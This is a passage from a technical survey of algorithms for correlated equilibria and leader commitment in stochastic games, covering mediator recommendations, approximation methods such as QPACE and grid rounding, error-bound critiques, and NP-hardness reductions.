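No play follows the last step, so defecting there earns more than cooperating whatever the other player does, and both players defect and get 0. At the step before, the continuation is therefore worth 0 whether or not the game goes on. Both players face the same payoffs as at the last step, so they defect again. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step. It also applies to correlated equilibria, so a mediator can't prevent the players from defecting.

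Cutting the game off after 20 steps removes payoffs worth only 3 · (2/3)²⁰, about 0.0009, to each player at the start, but it lowers the best equilibrium payoff from 3 to 0. The cut-off barely changes the payoffs from a fixed pair of strategies, but an equilibrium has to satisfy the incentive constraint at every step, and near the end the missing rewards are large compared with the gain from defecting.

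The finite game corresponds exactly to an iteration that starts with (0, 0) in every state. After k rounds, the sets contain the payoffs of all equilibria of the k-step game, and for this game they only ever contain (0, 0). Starting with the box also cuts the game off after k steps, but lets the mediator make promises about what would have followed. In general, starting with sets that are too small can eliminate real equilibria. Starting with the box keeps all of them, and later rounds remove the false promises.

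### Reading off a strategy during play

The achievable sets give payoffs, but the players need recommendations. The mediator can compute these as the game goes along, using the sets and one promised vector:

1. Choose a target vector v from the achievable set of the starting state.
2. Find a distribution x and promises w that support v in the current state s.
3. Draw a joint action a from x and privately recommend to each player their own part.
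4. Observe the actual joint action b and the next state s′. Replace v with w(a, b; s′) and return to step 2.

A suitable x and w always exist, because every promise belongs to the achievable set of the state where it applies. If the mediator always solves step 2 in the same way, it needs to remember only the current state and the promised vector, because how play reached them does not affect its later recommendations.

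In the Breakup Game, suppose the target is (1, −0.5) on player 1's turn. The mediator tells player 1 to pass. Since passing pays nothing, the promise for player 2's turn must be the target divided by 0.9, or about (1.11, −0.56). To keep it, the mediator tells player 2 to exit with probability 19/99 and to pass otherwise. What happens next depends on how player 2 responds:

- If player 2 exits, the game ends with payoffs of (2, −1).
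- If player 2 passes as instructed, the promise for player 1's turn is (1, −0.5) again.
- If player 2 passes after being told to exit, the promise becomes (1, −2), and the mediator tells player 1 to exit.

When player 2 passes, the game always moves to the same state, but the mediator uses the promise to decide whether to continue as before or to punish. On player 1's turn, passing and exiting are both worth exactly 1 to player 1, so player 1 obeys too.

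An algorithm can find the recommendation after a history of length t by replaying that history and repeating step 2 once for each past step and once for the current one. The history-dependent rule may have recommendations for exponentially many histories, but the algorithm computes only those along the history that occurred.

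## Approximating the achievable payoffs and the best correlated equilibrium

A computer can't run the update Φ exactly for long, because it has to store each set as a list of corners or faces, which can grow with every round. The sets may also keep shrinking forever without reaching their limit. An algorithm needs a simpler description of the sets and a rule for when to stop. Both cause errors, which must stay small enough that players have little reason to disobey their recommendations.

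### A set with infinitely many corners

Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov (2020), in *Algorithms for Stochastic Games with Perfect Monitoring*, study equilibria in which players see a public random draw before each step and then choose their actions without further randomisation. They found a three-player repeated game whose set of equilibrium payoffs has infinitely many corners.

The discount factor γ is 1/2, and payoffs include the factor 1 − γ. Only four joint actions can occur in equilibrium. One gives every player a payoff of 4 and is an equilibrium of the one-shot game. In each of the other three, two players get 8 and the third gets 0.

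Suppose the players choose the joint action that gives payoffs (8, 8, 0). Player 3 could get 3 by deviating, and the harshest credible threat is to hold player 3 to their lowest equilibrium payoff, p. The worst equilibrium for player 3 starts with this joint action, so p = ½ · 3 + ½ · p, which gives p = 3. Player 3 will therefore accept 0 now only if promised at least 6 afterwards, since ½ · 0 + ½ · 6 = 3.

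This condition turns old corners into new ones. Take a corner (x, y, 3). The game is symmetric, so (3, x, y) is also achievable, and a public draw can mix it with (4, 4, 4) so that player 3 expects exactly 6. If the players get (8, 8, 0) first and this mixture afterwards, their payoffs are

( 6 − 1/(y − 4), 6 + (x − 4)/(y − 4), 3 ).

Starting from (5.5, 7.5, 3), the first two payoffs become (5.714, 6.429), then (5.588, 6.706), then (5.630, 6.587). They approach (5.618, 6.618) but never reach it, and every point on the way is a corner of the final set. In the *Supplement to "Algorithms for Stochastic Games with Perfect Monitoring"* (2020), Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov prove that, from a suitable starting set, every round of the update adds 12 corners. After five rounds, a plot of the set looks the same as a plot of its limit. The extra corners hardly affect the payoffs, but an exact algorithm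 would never finish listing them.

### Fixed face directions

Mac Dermed and Isbell's 2009 algorithm limits the number of corners of each set by using a list of directions fixed in advance. After each update, for each direction h, the algorithm finds the largest value b of h · v over the exact set. It then keeps all vectors v that satisfy every inequality h · v ≤ b. The resulting set is slightly larger than the exact one and has at most one face per direction.

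MacDermed and colleagues illustrate this with the game of chicken and eight directions: left, right, up, down and the four diagonals. The exact set has corners (7, 2), (5.25, 5.25), (2, 7) and (3.6, 3.6). The approximation contains every pair of payoffs that are both between 2 and 7, total between 7.2 and 10.5, and differ by at most 5. It includes (7, 3.5), which is about 0.71 outside the exact set. The highest total payoff is 10.5 in both sets, because (1, 1) is one of the eight directions.

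Like the starting box, the approximation has to be too large rather than too small, so that no round discards a real equilibrium.

The directions also have to stay the same from round to round. If an algorithm picked new ones each time, the approximate set could extend beyond the previous round's set and undo the update's progress. With fixed directions, no face can move outwards when the exact set shrinks.

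Mac Dermed and Isbell's algorithm stops when no set shrinks by more than ε₁ in a round. According to their paper, this takes O(1/ε₁) rounds, the final sets contain every exact equilibrium payoff, and no player can gain more than ε₁/(1 − γ) by deviating from the rule derived from the sets.

They tested the method on games with known solutions, including the Breakup Game, where the sets had converged by the 50th round. They also ran it on a random game with 100 states and two players with two actions each, using 6, 12, 36 or 120 directions. Their theory could not guarantee convergence with 36 or fewer directions, but only the version with 6 ever failed to converge, and the version with 12 was the fastest. The running time grew in proportion to the number of states, but the number of joint actions limited the method much more. In each state, the algorithm solves a linear program with several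 objectives to find a whole frontier of payoffs, and this became impractical beyond about 15 joint actions or four players.

### QPACE: one linear program per face

MacDermed and colleagues removed much of this cost in 2011 with an algorithm called QPACE. It also uses fixed directions h₁, …, hₘ, but never lists any corners. The set for state s is

V(s) = { v : hⱼ · v ≤ bⱼ(s) for j = 1, …, m },

so QPACE has to store only the m offsets bⱼ(s).

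Each round starts by working out what can follow each joint action. If the next state is random, the expected promise is a weighted average of one vector from each possible next state. The furthest such average in a given direction is the average of the furthest vectors, so QPACE only has to add offsets:

qⱼ(s, a) = hⱼ · r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) bⱼ(s′).

A method that stores corners has to combine them instead of adding offsets, and two next states whose sets have ten corners each already give 100 combinations. Adding offsets is exact for two players and introduces a small error for three or more.

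QPACE then moves each face inwards as far as the players' incentives allow. Let x(a) be the probability that the mediator recommends a. The promise that follows a is also unknown, so the incentive constraint multiplies two unknowns. QPACE avoids this by using the product itself as an unknown: u(a) is x(a) times the vector of total payoffs from a, including the current reward. For face j in state s, the program is

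maximise Σ hⱼ · u(a)

subject to

- Σ uᵢ(a) ≥ Σ x(a) [ rᵢ(s, a[i→d]) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a[i→d]) pᵢ(s′) ] for every player i, recommendation c and alternative action d, where the outer sums run over the joint actions a in which player i's part is c;
- hₖ · u(a) ≤ x(a) qₖ(s, a) for every face k and joint action a;
- Σ x(a) = 1, with no probability negative.

The maximum is the new offset bⱼ(s). With two players and two actions each, the program's unknowns are four probabilities and eight payoffs. With ten states and eight faces per state, there are 80 such programs to solve per round.

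The threats here are the punishment values pᵢ(s′). MacDermed and colleagues point out that credible threats could take their place, as further unknowns restricted to the current sets in the same way as the promises. (A further variant drops one player's incentive constraints, for games in which that player commits to a strategy.)

The programs for a given face differ from round to round only in the numbers qₖ(s, a), so the previous solution is usually close to the new one. QPACE therefore starts from the previous solution. In tests, this reduced the average number of steps per program from about 100 in the first round to fewer than three by the sixth, while without reuse the average settled at about 70. After the tenth round, reuse cut the time per round from 1.5 seconds to 0.2.

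The standard test used random games with 10 states, two players with two actions each, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. QPACE was about 240 times faster than the 2009 algorithm and handled extra players and actions better. Its running time rose steeply as ε shrank, because each extra digit of accuracy multiplies the number of faces. For very small ε, QPACE was slower than the 2009 algorithm because many achievable sets have only a few corners. The 2009 algorithm can list these directly, while QPACE still solves a program for every face.

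### Skipping ahead when incentives are slack

Even with simple sets, convergence can be slow when γ is close to 1. In the game that continues only while both players cooperate, each round removed a third of the remaining error in the highest equal payoff. With γ = 0.99, each round would remove only 1% of a comparable error.

Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov avoid many of these rounds by checking whether players are close to deviating. In a repeated game whose payoffs include the factor 1 − γ, suppose v is a corner of the equilibrium payoff set, and the players reach it by playing a joint action a and then receiving the promise w. There are two cases.

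- If every player strictly prefers to obey, the promise can move slightly from w towards v without anyone wanting to deviate. This would push the total payoff slightly beyond v, on the side away from w. The vector v would then lie between two equilibrium payoffs, which is impossible for a corner unless w = v. The players therefore repeat a forever.
- If some player is indifferent between obeying and deviating, that player's promise must equal a particular number. The algorithm then has to look up which promises the current set allows.

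When the incentive constraint is slack, the algorithm can solve for the payoff directly. In the cooperation game, a promise of 1.5 is enough to make players cooperate, so the constraint is slack at a payoff of 3. The algorithm finds this payoff by solving v = 1 + (2/3)v rather than approaching it gradually. With several states, it solves one linear equation per state, as strategy iteration (which Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov call by its other common name, policy iteration) does when it evaluates a strategy. When an incentive constraint binds, the algorithm takes the promise from the previous round's sets, as value iteration would.

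The algorithm doesn't need to determine in advance which case applies. For each joint action and direction, each of the two calculations gives an upper limit on how far the payoffs can extend. The algorithm takes the lower of the two limits, then picks the joint action for which this lower limit is highest.

The number of players matters in this argument because fixing one player's promise restricts w to a line when there are two players and to a plane when there are three. A line crosses the edge of a convex set at most twice, so a joint action in a two-player repeated game can produce at most five corners: two for each player whose incentives might bind, and one from repeating the action forever. With three players, the plane intersects the set in a polygon that may have any number of corners, each of which can produce a new corner, as happened in the example with infinitely many. Abreu,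 Brooks and Sannikov use results of this kind to bound the complexity of computing equilibrium payoffs in two-player stochastic games.

They compared their algorithm with their own implementation of an older method by Judd, Yeltekin and Conklin, which uses fixed directions and ordinary value iteration. The test game has three players, two states and γ = 2/3. Each player decides whether to contribute to a common project. A contribution costs the contributor 3 and gives each of the three players 2, so each player would rather let the others contribute. Both methods started with the same 214 directions.

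| Method | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, fixed directions | 49 | 3 min 38 s |
| New algorithm, fixed directions | 44 | 3.5 s |
| New algorithm, changing directions | 45 | 2.9 to 3.1 s |

Most of the speed-up came from handling slack incentives separately, since the version with fixed directions was nearly as fast. Changing the directions during the calculation gave a more precise description. The exact sets have nine face directions, and three of five runs finished with exactly those nine, while the other two finished with ten. The comparison covers only this game and one implementation of the older method, so the speed-up may differ in size in other games.

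Another application of the algorithm is insurance among three players who have random incomes and can make transfers to each other. No court enforces these transfers, so each player pays only to keep receiving help later. If players 2 and 3 sign a binding contract to pool their incomes, they depend less on player 1. Their lowest combined equilibrium payoff rises from about 0.805 to 1.04, so the threat of ending cooperation has less effect on them. In the computed example, this outweighed the benefit of the contract, and the best combinations of payoffs for player 1 and the pair became worse.

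An outer approximation is not enough to prove that any particular payoff is achievable. To prove that, Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov compute a second collection of sets, subtracting a small penalty ε from the payoffs in each round. These smaller sets are self-generating, so they contain only equilibrium payoffs. In a two-player risk-sharing game with ε = 10⁻⁶, the inner and outer sets agreed to within about 10⁻⁶.

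### Rounding the sets to a grid

Gan and Majumdar give an algorithm that finds a nearly best correlated equilibrium within a proven time bound. They consider n players and a mediator whose own payoff may represent the total payoff or any other objective, so the payoff sets have n + 1 dimensions. They scale rewards so that every discounted total lies between −1/2 and 1/2.

The user chooses two tolerances: ε for the mediator's payoff and δ for each player's gain from disobeying. The algorithm uses a grid with spacing

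ξ = (1 − γ) · min(ε, δ/2)

and proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a box slightly larger than the range of possible totals in every state.
2. For each state s, find all grid points within ξ of the updated set Φ(V)(s), where distance means the largest difference in any coordinate.
3. Replace V(s) with the smallest convex set that contains these grid points.
4. Stop if no set has changed. Otherwise, return to step 2.

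The algorithm keeps grid points near Φ(V)(s) as well as those inside it, because a thin set might contain no grid points. This way it keeps the entire cell around every vector in Φ(V)(s), so it never loses an equilibrium payoff.

A linear program determines whether to keep a grid point by searching for a vector, within ξ of the point, that some recommendations and promises can support. It replaces products of unknowns in the same way as QPACE.

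The grid also provides the stopping rule. The sets never grow, and each is determined by its grid points, so every round except the last removes at least one grid point from some state's set. With S states, the algorithm takes at most S · (1/ξ + 2)ⁿ⁺¹ rounds.

The cooperation game with γ = 2/3 shows how large the remaining error can be. With payoffs on their original scale and a grid spacing of 0.1, each round replaces the highest equal payoff v with the highest grid point not exceeding 1 + (2/3)v + 0.1. Starting from 6, v falls to 5.1, 4.5, 4.1, 3.8, 3.6, 3.5, 3.4 and then 3.3, where it stays. The mediator promises each player 3.3, but the players get 3 by cooperating forever, a difference of exactly 0.1/(1 − γ).

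Gan and Majumdar prove that the error is never larger than this by imagining a sponsor. When the mediator wants to deliver a target vector, the sets may support only a vector up to ξ away. The sponsor pays each player the difference, or collects it if it is negative. With these payments, the mediator keeps every promise exactly and nobody gains by disobeying. Without them, a player's total changes by at most

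ξ + γξ + γ²ξ + … = ξ/(1 − γ) = min(ε, δ/2),

whether or not the player obeys. The mediator therefore loses at most ε. A player may lose up to δ/2 by obeying and gain up to δ/2 from a deviation, so the total temptation is at most δ. Since the final sets contain every exact equilibrium payoff, the best target is at least as good as the best exact equilibrium. The resulting rule is therefore (ε, δ)-optimal.

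During play, the mediator computes recommendations the same way as with the exact sets, but it also has to round each promise to a nearby grid point, because otherwise the fractions could gain digits at every step. Halving the grid spacing leaves room for the rounding error.

The total running time is polynomial in the size of the game and

( 1 / (εδ(1 − γ)) )ⁿ⁺¹.

For ε = 0.1, δ = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the grid spacing is 0.01. Each state then has up to 102³ grid points, or about a million, with two players, and about 10¹² with five. The algorithm as stated is therefore impractical for most games, and the paper reports no experiments. But if ε, δ and γ are fixed, the running time can still be polynomial in the input size even though the grid grows exponentially with the number of players, because complete payoff tables do too.

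The dependence on accuracy is harder to avoid in general. For two-player turn-taking games, Zhang and colleagues give a method whose running time grows only polylogarithmically as the permitted error shrinks.

### Turn-taking games with many players

A turn-taking game has a short description even with many players, because the table for each state only needs to list one player's actions. For such games, an algorithm that is exponential in n is no longer polynomial in the input size. Gan and Majumdar remove this exponential dependence by tracking only the players who have acted recently. Their method also works if several players act at once, as long as at most a constant number c of them, counting the mediator, can affect any one state.

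The algorithm adds the last λ states to the description of the current one, where

λ = log(ξ/4) / log γ.

It then tracks payoffs only for players who could act in one of these λ + 1 states, which is at most (λ + 1)c players. For everyone else, it accepts any promise in the starting box. This is safe because an incorrect promise matters only if it affects a decision. If a player last acted more than λ steps ago, the error had a weight of less than γ^λ in that decision, and λ is large enough to keep such errors within the tolerances.

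The running time is polynomial in the number of players, but the exponents can be huge. With γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.01, the algorithm has to keep track of 57 earlier states, so the bound contains the 58th power of the number of states. The theorem therefore shows that the running time need not grow exponentially with the number of players, but it does not provide a practical method for patient players.

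### Why the algorithm needs both tolerances

The algorithm lets players gain up to δ by disobeying, in addition to its tolerance ε for the value, because a tiny change in incentives can eliminate the best equilibrium. In the cooperation game with γ = 1/2, cooperating forever is worth 1/(1 − 1/2) = 2, exactly as much as defecting, so cooperation is just possible. If γ were 0.499, cooperating would be worth about 1.996, so both players would defect and get 0. An algorithm that makes small rounding errors can't reliably distinguish the two games. The inner approximation with a penalty would also miss cooperation at γ = 1/2, however small the penalty.

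Gan and Majumdar use a more elaborate game to show that exact obedience may require irrational probabilities. Two players decide in turn whether to enter, and the mediator gets 1/2 if both do and −1/2 otherwise. If both enter, the mediator takes a certain action with probability p. After adjusting for discounting, entering is worth p to player 1 and −p to player 2.

If a player refuses to enter, the mediator punishes them in a zero-sum stochastic game. The lowest payoff it can impose is √(11/3) − 1, about 0.915, on player 1, and the negative of that number on player 2. Player 1 therefore enters only if p is at least √(11/3) − 1, and player 2 only if p is at most that number. Both enter only if p equals √(11/3) − 1, which is irrational. A rule that uses only rational probabilities therefore gives the mediator −1/2, while the best rule gives 1/2, the largest possible difference.

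If players tolerate a small loss, both will enter at any fraction close enough to 0.915. This solves the problem only if the algorithm's rule is allowed the tolerance and the rule it is compared with is not. For any δ below 1, Gan and Majumdar can change the rewards so that players need the whole tolerance just to make entering worthwhile. The best rule with tolerance δ then again requires an irrational probability. The definition of (ε, δ)-optimality therefore compares an approximate equilibrium with the best exact one.

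An algorithm could also store irrational numbers symbolically, as solutions of equations. Exact methods of this kind exist for zero-sum stochastic games, but Gan and Majumdar note that they take exponential time.

They also state that without a tolerance for disobedience, even getting within a constant factor of the best value is NP-hard. However, their paper proves NP-hardness only for stationary and time-dependent rules, not for history-dependent ones. The irrational example is therefore the better-supported reason for relaxing incentives, although it excludes only rules written with fractions. Neither obstacle applies to two-player turn-taking games with a finite horizon, where Zhang and colleagues can compute an exact optimum.

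### How well the earlier guarantees hold

Gan and Majumdar object that the algorithms of 2009 and 2011 "lack formal analysis to substantiate the key claims." The 2009 paper does contain a short proof, and the part showing that the final sets contain every exact equilibrium payoff is convincing. The starting sets are too large, the update never discards an achievable payoff, and the approximation only adds vectors.

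The argument for the error bound has a gap. Mac Dermed and Isbell imagine giving players a bonus in each state equal to how much that state's set shrank in the last round, and conclude that the sets would have stopped changing in this modified game. But a set may shrink at one corner and stay the same everywhere else, so a single bonus per state can't generally compensate for the change. Gan and Majumdar's proof uses the same idea, but its sponsor makes payments that depend on the history and the current promise. Their proof also counts the error twice, once for obeying and once for deviating, so ε₁/(1 − γ) should probably be 2ε₁/(1 − γ).

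The bound of O(1/ε₁) rounds has a similar problem. Every round before the last shrinks some set by at least ε₁ somewhere, but different rounds may shrink different parts of different sets. The paper's reasoning therefore supports only a bound that also grows with the number of states and faces.

The paper's formula for spacing the directions also gives too few of them when the set is thin, although it gives enough for a disc. For two players, payoffs between −10 and 10 and a permitted error of 0.1, the formula requires 32 directions. Suppose the exact set is a line segment of length 20, and the direction perpendicular to it falls midway between two of the 32. The approximation then extends almost 1 beyond the segment, which is almost ten times the permitted error. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 315 directions. The method is still valid, but high accuracy requires more computation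 than the formula implies.

QPACE takes its error bounds from the 2009 paper, so it has the same gaps. MacDermed and colleagues also conclude that no player can gain more than ε by deviating, but the bound they rely on divides the error by 1 − γ, which makes it ten times as large at their standard γ of 0.9.

These problems look fixable. Gan and Majumdar's sponsor argument works whenever every vector in V(s) lies within a small distance of Φ(V)(s), with or without a grid. The sets at the start of QPACE's last round satisfy this condition if the directions are close enough together, so the argument should also cover the version of QPACE with credible threats. The number of rounds is also easy to bound. QPACE stops when every offset changes by less than ε/2, so each earlier round lowers at least one offset by ε/2 or more. If no offset can fall by more than W in total, QPACE takes at most 2SmW/ε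 + 1 rounds on a game with S states and m faces per state.

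## Commitment by one player: what it gains and where it becomes hard

The achievable sets described so far account for every player's incentives. If one player, the leader, can commit to a strategy, the leader's own incentives no longer matter. The leader can also threaten any punishment, even one that would hurt the leader to carry out.

Police patrols fit this model because an attacker can watch them before choosing a target. Letchford's *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* (2013) reports that Los Angeles International Airport has used such calculations to schedule vehicle checkpoints and canine patrols since 2007. The Federal Air Marshal Service and the Coast Guard in Boston later adopted similar systems.

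### One-shot games

*Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games* (Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, 2012) begins with this game, in which the row player is the leader.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Without commitment, the leader plays Up, which is better whatever the follower does. The follower replies with Left, and the leader gets 1. By committing to Down, the leader makes Right the best reply and gets 2. If the leader instead commits to playing each row with probability 1/2, the follower is indifferent between Left and Right, and the leader gets 2.5 if the follower chooses Right.

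The usual assumption is that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Without it, no commitment would be optimal. The leader could play Down with probability 0.51 and get 2.49, or with probability 0.501 and get 2.499, but could never reach 2.5.

Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 how to find the best commitment with linear programs. Once the leader has committed, the follower faces an ordinary decision problem and has no need to randomise. The leader can therefore consider each follower action b in turn and look for the best mixture x that makes b a best reply:

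maximise Σ x(a) r₁(a, b)

subject to

- Σ x(a) r₂(a, b) ≥ Σ x(a) r₂(a, b′) for every alternative b′;
- Σ x(a) = 1, with no probability negative.

In the example, Left is a best reply only if the leader plays Up at least as often as Down, and the program for Left has value 1. Right is a best reply only if the leader plays Down at least as often as Up, and the program for Right has value 2.5. The leader uses the solution with the higher value.

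Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, merged these programs into one. Let x(a, b) be the probability that the leader plays a and recommends b to the follower:

maximise Σ x(a, b) r₁(a, b)

subject to

- Σ x(a, b) r₂(a, b) ≥ Σ x(a, b) r₂(a, b′) for every recommendation b and alternative b′, where the sums run over a;
- Σ x(a, b) = 1 over all pairs, with no probability negative.

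This is the program for the leader's best correlated equilibrium, except that the leader's incentive constraints are missing.

The merged program lets the leader send informative recommendations, but these don't help when there is only one follower. The leader's expected payoff is an average over the recommendations, so some recommendation b gives at least that average. The leader can commit to the mixture that went with b. The follower was willing to choose b when it was recommended, so they will choose it against the same mixture without a recommendation. The leader therefore does at least as well without signals as in any correlated equilibrium.

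In Conitzer and Korzhyk's tests on games with 50 actions per player, the merged program was usually much faster than 50 separate ones, except on random zero-sum games. Preliminary tests suggested that the merged program scales less well to larger games.

### Several followers

With two or more followers, recommendations can help even in a one-shot game. Conitzer and Korzhyk give an example in which a refuge manager is the leader, and a lion and a photographer are the followers. The manager goes to one of two open places, A or B. The lion goes to A, B or a hiding place, and the photographer goes to A, B or home.

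- The manager gets 2 for meeting the lion, 1 if the lion is in the other open place, and 0 if it hides.
- The lion gets 1 if it meets nobody and 0 otherwise.
- The photographer gets 2 for meeting the lion, 1 for staying home, and 0 for an unsuccessful trip.

The manager's best plan is to toss a coin to choose between A and B, tell the lion to go to the other place, and tell the photographer to stay home. The lion then meets nobody, a photographer who went out would find the lion only half the time, and the manager gets 1. Without commitment, the manager would break this plan by joining the lion.

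Without signals, the manager can get at most 1/2. The lion can always get 1 by hiding, so it will go to A only if the manager is certain to be at B. The photographer can anticipate this, and will stay home only if the lion is at A no more than half the time.

The merged program extends to any number of followers and can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. If the followers instead play the Nash equilibrium that is best for the leader, finding the optimal commitment is NP-hard. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study leaders who can also promise payments that depend on the outcome. With signals, that problem also has an efficient algorithm for any number of players.

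### The timing of a signal

In stochastic games, signals can help a leader who has only one follower. Consider a two-step game adapted from Letchford and colleagues, without discounting. The follower first chooses between ending the game, with payoffs of (0, 1), and moving to state C, where the players face this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 0.1 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |

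The leader gets something only if the players reach Up and Left. Without signals, the follower will choose Left in C only if the leader plays Up with probability at least 20/21. But C is then worth at most 0.1 to the follower, so the follower ends the game immediately and takes 1.

With signals, the leader can toss a fair coin on arrival in C. The leader plays Up and recommends Left after heads, and plays Down and recommends Right after tails. The follower expects (0.1 + 2)/2 = 1.05 from C, so goes there, and the leader expects 1. In a one-shot game, the leader could drop the less profitable recommendation. Here, the leader earns nothing when recommending Right, but the chance of that recommendation persuades the follower to enter C.

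Sometimes a signal must also arrive between two of the follower's decisions. In another of their examples, play can pass through three states:

- In S, the follower can end the game with payoffs of (0, 2) or go to F.
- In F, the follower can end the game with payoffs of (2, 1) or go to C.
- In C, the leader chooses Up, which pays (0, 3), or Down, which pays (0.1, 0).

Suppose the leader tosses a fair coin to choose between Up and Down. The result depends on when the follower learns the choice.

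- If the follower learns it before acting in S, they take the 2 there whenever the choice is Down, since continuing would give them only 1. If the choice is Up, they continue to C and get 3. The leader gets 0 either way.
- If the follower learns it in F, they continue to C if the choice is Up and stop if it is Down. They expect (3 + 1)/2 = 2 from F, so they are willing to leave S, and the leader expects 1.
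- If the follower learns it only in C, they expect 1.5 from C while in F and would not stop there. But 1.5 is less than the 2 available in S, so they never leave S, and the leader gets 0.

If the signal comes too early or too late, the leader can get at most about 0.03, from the small payoff for Down, whatever the coin's probabilities are.

That payment comes from a later summary by Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, in *Computing Stackelberg Strategies in Stochastic Games*. The original version pays the leader nothing for either action in C, so the leader is willing to follow a mediator's coin toss even without commitment. With the payment, a leader who can't commit always plays Down and the follower takes the 2 in S, so the leader needs both commitment and signals.

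The step-by-step recommendations of an EFCE have the right timing. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) used this idea to formally define the Stackelberg EFCE (SEFCE) for the first time.

### Commitment and correlation can each be worth far more

Letchford and colleagues also proved that neither commitment nor correlation can generally replace the other. The advantage of commitment can be unbounded even in a one-shot game. For a small positive ε, let the payoffs be

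| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | ε, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 1 − ε, 1 |

Up is always better for the leader, so the only correlated equilibrium is Up and Left, which gives the leader ε. The leader gets 1 − ε by committing to Down. For ε = 0.01, that is 0.99 instead of 0.01, and the ratio between the two payoffs grows without limit as ε approaches 0.

The opposite gap needs two steps. The first step has these payoffs:

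| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | go to C | 0, 0.5 |
| Down | 2ε, 0 | ε, ε |

In C, the players get (1, ε) from Up and Right, (ε, 1) from Down and Left, and nothing otherwise. (These payoffs already include the discount for the second step.)

When play reaches C, a mediator can toss a fair coin to choose between the two profitable outcomes. Each player's expected payoff is then (1 + ε)/2, which is enough to make both want to reach C. For ε = 0.01, the leader expects 0.505.

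A leader who commits without signals can get at most 2ε, or 0.02. The follower can get 0.5 at the first step, so they will go to C only if it is worth at least that much. To make it worth that much, the leader must play Down in C at least half the time. The follower then replies with Left, which leaves the leader with at most ε. The other outcomes of the first step give the leader at most 2ε.

### A leader with little memory: satisfying a formula

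Letchford and colleagues classified the problem of finding an optimal commitment by the leader's memory and ability to send signals.

| Leader's memory | With signals | Without signals |
|---|---|---|
| None (stationary strategies) | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A fixed number of steps | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| The whole history | open | NP-hard |

The proofs for leaders with no memory or limited memory start from 3SAT, which is NP-hard. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

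In the corresponding game, chance picks a clause, and the leader chooses one of its three parts. Each variable also has its own state, where the leader chooses True, which pays the follower 1, or False, which pays nothing. Leaving out discounting, which the proof cancels by scaling the rewards, the follower has these choices:

- If the leader chose a variable x, the follower can give the leader 1 and go to x's state, or take 1 and end the game. The follower will give the leader 1 only if the leader is certain to choose True in x's state.
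- If the leader chose "not x", the follower can give the leader 1 and end the game with nothing, or go to x's state. The follower will give the leader 1 only if the leader is certain to choose False there.

A stationary leader must use the same rule in x's state after every clause. The leader can therefore guarantee a payoff of 1 exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula. Signals don't help, because a stationary leader can't make the choice in x's state depend on an earlier signal.

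If the leader remembers the last h steps, the proof inserts h waiting states before each variable's state, so that the leader has forgotten which clause play came from when they have to choose. A leader with full memory could make x true after one clause and false after another, and would get a payoff of 1 from any formula. The reduction therefore works only because the leader must treat different routes to a state alike, and the same restriction makes optimal stationary correlated equilibria hard to find.

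### A leader with full memory: filling a knapsack

For leaders with full memory but no signals, the proof uses the knapsack problem. Each of N items has a value pᵢ and a weight wᵢ, and the task is to pick the most valuable set of items whose total weight is at most W. Letchford and Conitzer had used this reduction in 2010 for game trees with chance moves. Without discounting, the game works as follows:

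1. The follower either quits, losing W, or lets chance draw one of the N items.
2. If chance draws item i, the follower can accept it, which pays the leader N·pᵢ and costs the follower N·wᵢ, or refuse it.
3. If the follower refuses, the leader can punish them with a loss of N·wᵢ or let them go free.

The follower accepts an item only if the leader is certain to punish a refusal, and the leader gets nothing from a refused item. The leader must therefore choose which items to enforce with certainty. The leader's expected payoff is the total value of those items. The follower's expected loss from playing is their total weight, so the follower will play only if that weight is at most W. Memory does not help here because play can reach each state in only one way.

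Signals would make this game easy to solve. Suppose W = 4 and there are two items, the first with value 6 and weight 3, the second with value 5 and weight 2. Without signals, the leader can enforce only one of them and gets at most 6. With signals, the leader can always enforce the second item and enforce the first with probability 2/3, telling the follower whether it will be enforced before the follower decides whether to accept it. The follower's expected loss is then 2 + (2/3)·3 = 4, and the leader's expected payoff is 5 + (2/3)·6 = 9. Because the leader can include fractions of items in this way, the best solution is to take the items with the most value per unit of weight first.

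Neither reduction works for the open case in the table, a leader with both full memory and signals. Letchford and colleagues propose an approximate solution for this case, a version of QPACE without the leader's incentive constraints. Gan and Majumdar's algorithm also applies, because their mediator may take actions itself and has no incentive constraints. Both methods allow errors, so they don't establish how hard it is to find an exact optimum.

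### Planning against every possible response

Researchers are still looking for practical methods that don't use signals. Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues (2025), in *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games*, prove that finding the best deterministic stationary commitment is NP-hard. They also explain why ordinary backward induction can't find an optimal commitment. The leader's choice in a late state affects what the follower does earlier, so the leader can't optimise that choice separately. Their example is a centipede game, in which the players take turns either ending the game or letting a pot of money grow. Backward induction ends the game immediately with payoffs of (1, 0), even though a longer game could give the players (2, 4).

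The algorithm keeps track of all the ways the follower might have responded so far. For each one, it stores the probability of each history and the payoffs both players have collected. When the leader chooses a rule for the next step, the algorithm updates every entry under every possible follower response to that rule. At the end, it keeps the entries with the highest payoff for the follower and picks the one that is best for the leader.

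This turns the game into a planning problem for the leader alone without losing any optimal solution. But even a follower who ignores the history and has two options at each step has 2²⁰ possible responses over 20 steps, about a million. If the leader's later choices don't depend on history, the algorithm can discard an entry when another has the same probabilities for the current state, a payoff at least as high for both players, and a higher payoff for one of them. Dibangoye and colleagues prove error bounds for the resulting approximations and report higher leader payoffs and shorter running times than earlier methods.

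### Trees, graphs and chance moves

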